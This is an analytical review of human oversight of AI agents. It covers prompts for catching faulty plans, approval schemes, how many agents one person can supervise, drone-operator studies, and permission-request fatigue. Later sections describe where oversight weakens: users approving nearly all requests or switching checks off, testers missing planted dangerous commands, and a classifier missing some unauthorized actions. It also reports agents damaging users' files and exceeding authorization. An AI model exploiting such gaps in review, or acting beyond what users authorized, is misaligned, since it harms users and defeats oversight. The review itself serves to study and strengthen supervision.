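The prompts did not significantly change workload (H = 2.99, p = .39). Participants rated the warm-up as lighter than the other tasks, so the questionnaire would probably have detected a large increase from the prompts too. But the workload score is a plain average of five NASA-TLX scales, including a performance scale on which a high rating meant success. Unless the researchers reversed that scale, including it could have hidden a difference in effort. Participants also rated how mentally demanding the prompts themselves were. They rated the assumptions prompt lowest, significantly below both prompts together but not significantly below the what-if prompt.

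The groups differed more in what they caught:

| | Control | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Overreliance on faulty plans | In between | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Underreliance on sound plans | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Accuracy of feedback | Third | Best | Worst | Second |
| Accuracy in the regression, as published | 52% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
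| The same figures with right and wrong swapped | 48% | 67% | 42% | 58% |

People with the assumptions prompt accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than people with the what-if prompt (p = .008). No other difference in overreliance was significant, nor was any difference in underreliance. Because the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, the study does not show that the prompt reduced overreliance, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it was the most effective at doing so.

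The effect size (Cramér's V = 0.19) corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points between the two prompts. The reported figures also imply that the test treated 285 judgements from 95 people as independent, so the p-value understates the uncertainty.

People using the assumptions prompt were also the most likely to change their rating of the plan after answering. The difference from the control group was statistically significant at first, but not after adjusting for individual differences and repeated answers from the same person. A changed rating isn't necessarily a better one, since a person can lose confidence in a sound plan.

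### A regression with the opposite result

The last two rows of the table come from a regression, an analysis that adjusts for the task and for differences between people. As published, it contradicts the simple comparison. It gives people with the assumptions prompt much lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, with an odds ratio of 0.45 (95% CI 0.27 to 0.75, p = .002). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the ratio follows from the adjusted accuracies of 33% and 52%:

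(0.33 ÷ 0.67) ÷ (0.52 ÷ 0.48) ≈ 0.45

The regression most likely counted wrong judgements as 1 and right ones as 0, which would explain why it ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simple comparison. The difference between tasks is also reversed, with people less accurate on faulty plans in the simple comparison but more accurate on them in the regression. The appendix describes 33% as the lowest accuracy but also as fewer incorrect judgements, and it describes the two analyses as consistent. That would make sense only if the percentages were error rates.

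Some details are still hard to explain. In the regression, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less accurate, when the opposite would be easier to understand. Reversing the coding would fix this, but it would also make people who enjoy difficult thinking slightly less accurate instead of slightly more. The appendix also compares the assumptions prompt with the control group and gives a p-value of .33 after correcting for multiple comparisons. With four groups, that correction should raise the uncorrected .002 only to about .01, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong.

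If the coding is reversed, the assumptions prompt more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2), but if the coding is correct, the prompt made people worse at judging plans. Reversed coding seems much more likely, though only the original data or a correction from the researchers could confirm it. Until then, the experiment is reasonable evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, and weak evidence for choosing it over no prompt.

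### Why one question may work better than another

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that finding an assumption is easier than imagining how a change would affect the rest of a plan. Their interviews with 12 other people give this some support. One participant called the what-if prompt "more mental work than I expected", and another said it interrupted their thinking. With the assumptions prompt, one person who hadn't known where to start went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source document.

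Both prompts also led people to look at parts of the material they had passed over. Five of the 12 had started with the draft and paid less attention to the plan. To answer a prompt, they had to look at the plan's steps, and many also returned to the source document. This may be useful even when the answer is unremarkable.

However, the assumptions prompt had another advantage, because some of its options hinted at the fault. For the app report, one option mentioned a balanced view, which the plan lacked. For the council summary, an option under the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which could easily remind a participant that the task had asked for action items. The what-if prompt listed only the steps already in the plan, so it couldn't include a missing one. The comparison may therefore show the effect of good hints as much as the value of thinking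 about assumptions.

GPT-4o helped write these options, and a working product would also depend on a model for this. Some of the published prompts contain mistakes. One mentions a 300-word limit that wasn't in the task, and another is about the second step of the news plan but quotes the first. A model that misinterpreted the request when writing the plan could make the same mistake when writing the questions.

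People's opinions of the prompts are less clear than the summary of the experiment suggests. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Half of the people interviewed liked the assumptions prompt best, while four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. In the main experiment, people rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. People therefore valued an extra question that had no clear benefit, which is a different problem from the one in 2021, when people disliked what worked.

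The timing of the prompts also limits what the experiment shows. Participants answered them after the draft was finished, when they could see the consequences of a bad step. A traveller approving the Lisbon plan has no draft to read. A question about assumptions might still be useful at that point, because the traveller can answer it without knowing which flight the agent will choose.

Asking reviewers about the assumptions behind a step could also supply rules that an automatic checker lacks. If asked about "return on Friday", the traveller might answer that any departure time will do, realise that this is false, and add a rule that the flight must leave after 8 p.m. Software could then check every flight the agent finds against that rule without asking the traveller again. None of these studies tested such questions together with automatic checks, and the method would still depend on the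 traveller choosing to think about that step.

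## How often to ask for approval and how many plans one person can handle

A traveller checking one plan has time to stop and think about a single step, but someone supervising six agents has less time for each plan. How much less depends on what the agents ask about, how often they ask, and what they do when nobody answers.

### Which actions need approval

An agent can ask for approval of the whole plan, of every step, or only of the steps that could do harm. For the Lisbon trip, that means one request, six requests, or two (one for each payment). Approving the whole plan takes the least time, but it happens before the agent has found any flights. Approving every step interrupts the traveller even for harmless searches. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, this kind of involvement added to people's effort and clearly improved the results of only one task in six.

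Asking for approval only at risky steps reduces interruptions, but the mistake may be in another step. For example, an agent might wrongly pick a noon flight, which does no harm until it pays for the ticket. The payment request is the last chance to stop the mistake, so it has to say "leaves Friday at noon, non-refundable" and not just "pay for flight".

Many requests lack this kind of detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

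Developers of coding agents tend to let them work freely inside the user's project and check actions that reach beyond it. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise edit the file that sets their own permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, partly because the user can review those edits later. An automatic classifier, not the user, judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and consults the user.

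Products also differ in how they let users respond to approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review, found approval requests in 15 products, some of which let the user attach a comment or edit the action before approving it. If a product accepts only "yes" or "no", a traveller who wants a later flight has to reject the payment and explain the change separately.

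### Consent or veto

An agent can wait for a person's approval before acting ("management by consent"), or act unless the person vetoes the action within a set time ("management by exception"). *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which one operator controlled four or five vehicles under management by consent and eight to twelve under management by exception.

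The larger number doesn't mean better decisions. The figures come from different studies, and in an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which the paper also cites, operators performed better under consent than under exception or manual control. The two rules also differ when the person is busy. If the traveller is in a meeting when the payment request arrives, an agent that needs consent will wait, and the fare may rise, while an agent that acts unless vetoed will buy the non-refundable ticket. Exception is therefore safer for steps that are easy to undo, such as adding a calendar entry.

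### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the fan-out model, developed by Olsen and Wood, to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What’s Wrong*, explain its two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends on it. While one robot runs, the person can attend to NT ÷ IT others, so the total is:

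N = NT ÷ IT + 1

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and its review takes 4, one person can supervise six agents. Cutting the review to 2.5 minutes raises the number to nine.

Cummings and colleagues later added wait time, which includes queues and the time a person needs to work out what is happening after switching tasks. If the traveller needs a minute to recall what a plan was for, each 4-minute review takes 5 minutes, and the number of agents falls from six to five. According to Bahodi and colleagues, including wait time lowered the estimates for uncrewed vehicles by 36% to 67%. In the traveller's example, a wait of about three minutes per review would cause a 36% drop.

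Even six agents is an upper limit, because six 4-minute reviews fill the whole 24-minute cycle, and they fit only if the requests arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model where running and review times vary randomly around the same averages, each request would wait nearly six minutes on average before its review began. The reviewer would still be idle about a fifth of the time, when there were no requests to review.

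The formula also ignores accuracy, so skipping the refund rules can raise the number as much as a better display would.

One reason to group questions together is that switching between tasks takes time. If an agent needs 4 minutes of review for every 20 minutes it runs, whether in one session or several, and the reviewer needs an extra minute to recall the plan at each interruption, then each interruption avoided saves the reviewer a minute.

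| Requests per 20 minutes of running | Review time for each | Agents one person can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 5 |
| 4 | 1 minute | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12 seconds | 1.8 |

Without the extra minute, the answer would be six in every row. The real difference is probably smaller, since a simple question may take only seconds to place. But some experimental evidence supports asking less often. Porat and colleagues cite a study of one operator supervising a network of vehicles, in which rapid replanning caused high workload and poorer overall performance.

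Grouping questions also has a drawback, because the agent must either wait or continue on a guess until it asks them. The Lisbon agent could hold a question about the hotel's breakfast until it has chosen a flight. But if it holds the question about Friday's departure time, it may choose a hotel and fill in a calendar around the wrong flight.

### What drone operators could manage

Porat and colleagues tested experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. In the first study, five operators monitored only the condition of the drones' systems, such as the engine and the communication link. The researchers improved the display in stages and added drones until the operators reached their limit.

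| Display | Drones per operator | Time to find the cause of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for one drone at a time, with a paper checklist | 5 | 13 minutes on average |
| All drones at once, with abnormal values marked | 10 (the most that fitted on the screen) | No improvement |
| Values grouped into four symbols per drone | 16 before operators felt they were losing control | No improvement |
| One symbol per drone on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 15–17 | No improvement |
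| Graphs added to show how each value had changed | 10 | Under 5 minutes in 95% of cases |

With the paper checklist, operators took five minutes to check one drone and found the work exhausting within an hour. Marking the abnormal values cut the check to two minutes, and operators then noticed most faults within about five seconds. The graphs helped them find the cause of a fault, but they spent more attention on diagnosis and so could supervise fewer drones. An aid that improves each review can therefore reduce how much one person can supervise. The same five people used every version in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

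Operators could handle far fewer drones when they had to direct the cameras and decide what to do. Ten operators kept a vehicle locked in view 31% of the time with one drone and 42% with two drones following it. With three drones, they had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven of the ten gave up before the end.

In a later study, operators working alone did manage three drones, using tools with features such as making a camera revisit a list of points automatically. They missed 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while a team of three without the tools missed 1%. But the team more often reported the same vehicle twice (25% versus 8%) and took longer to settle into the mission (13 minutes versus 3.5). With four drones, operators working alone felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds. Porat and colleagues concluded that one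 person could supervise up to 15 drones but control no more than three.

Noticing that an agent has stalled is like monitoring a drone's engine, while judging whether the agent's plan meets the request is closer to controlling the drone. Three may therefore be a better guide than 15 to how many plans one person can handle. However, a reviewer with no deadline could handle more, because a plan, unlike a video feed, does not change while the reviewer looks away.

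Combining different kinds of work also seems harder than doing more of one kind. In a study of ground vehicles, one person who both drove a vehicle and watched its cameras missed 6% of the obstacles, while two people who shared the work missed 3%. The same operators missed 4% when they only watched, even with cameras from five vehicles. Only three people took part in these two conditions, but the result suggests that a reviewer may cope better with five similar plans than with one plan and a task of their own.

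### Where warnings direct attention

Monitoring many systems is easier when a warning shows which one needs attention, but the warning can also draw attention away from everything else. Bahodi and colleagues had 21 people, mostly students, keep three or six simulated robots on their planned paths, with or without warnings in a list beside the map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the person had already redirected it.

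With six robots and no warnings, a median of two robots stopped in each 2.5-minute session, compared with none when there were warnings. People also reacted to a drifting robot sooner with warnings, by about two seconds with six robots and one second with three. The number of problems was the same with three robots as with six, so the extra difficulty came from having more places to look.

More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to redirect robots rather than watch them. Some of them felt they had lost their overview. The researchers did not track eye movements, so the only evidence of where people looked is what they said afterwards. The simulation could also detect exactly when a robot had left its path, but software can't detect every fault in a plan, and a reviewer who waits for warnings would miss the faults it can't detect.

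People also rated the robots as more capable when there were six of them. Each robot drifted less often, because the same number of problems was spread over more robots. When people were slow to react, some robots corrected themselves first, and one participant said this increased their trust. Someone running many agents could also come to see them as more capable, since each agent's mistakes would be further apart and some would do no visible harm.

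### How often people approve agents' requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported a 93% approval rate for permission requests. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with an occasional plan than with a constant stream of commands. But most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so people may be reading them before they approve. People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans are faulty.

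The 97% also excludes requests that never appeared because users had turned off permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

Surveys of developers have found similar results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy skipped close review more often. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may overstate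 how carefully people review.

Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. According to an anonymous summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, and the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

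One explanation is that experienced users had learned when to step in. Another is that people who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, while those who approve everything automatically have to interrupt it. According to Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default setting at the time required approval for every action. Some of the change may therefore have come from users adjusting the product to suit them. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

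### Checking less as the session goes on

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

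Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

Anthropic used the results to promote its automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed every action carefully. In August 2026, it made automatic checking the default for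 new sessions on four subscription plans, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Participants also checked less as sessions went on when He and colleagues tested their planning tool for teams of agents. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, participants often recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps. In the second half, as they tired and hurried to finish, they more often accepted results that looked plausible. The researchers observed this pattern but did not count the checks.

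He and colleagues also report that trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, and call the combination a "trust-fatigue paradox". But the first score measures participants' general trust in language models, and the second measures their trust in two specific tools that merged or split steps of a plan. The difference may therefore not reflect a change in trust. The evidence that checking declined is stronger than the evidence that growing trust caused the decline.

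If fatigue is the cause, a designer could put the riskiest approvals early in a session or limit how many one person handles before a break. Neither study tested these measures, and they wouldn't help a reviewer who checks less because earlier checks found nothing.

### Reviewing as a job

People who review AI output all day need a reason to keep paying attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this through four workshops, each with three people from psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers. That left less than 15 seconds to read each answer, compare it with a model solution and check the grade.

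Many participants tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses, making sure borderline cases were graded fairly, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches direct effort to where mistakes are likely or matter most. Choosing enjoyable answers may keep people motivated, but there is no reason to expect more mistakes in those answers.

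From the discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four things that reviewers need:

- a clear understanding of their role and tasks
- insight into what the system can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a way to contribute something meaningful
- contact with other reviewers and with the AI system

Faas and colleagues connected these needs to SMART, a model from organizational psychology whose name stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. A reviewer who answers permission requests all day has little of the first three, because the requests are repetitive, the reviewer rarely learns whether a decision was right, and someone else decides when the next request appears. The researchers derived the needs from discussions and paper prototypes, so the study doesn't show that a job designed around them would help people catch more errors.

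Work designed to let one person handle more systems can be less motivating. Porat and colleagues found that operators could handle the most systems when given a single narrow task, and they suggest that organizations consider more specialized roles. They also note that most organizations resist this because specialists might lack the skills to take over in an emergency. Giving each person fewer systems doesn't always make the work more engaging, and the teams of two who shared two drones found the mission so calm that they got bored. An employer could have people alternate between watching alerts from many agents and reviewing a few plans in depth, although neither study tested this.
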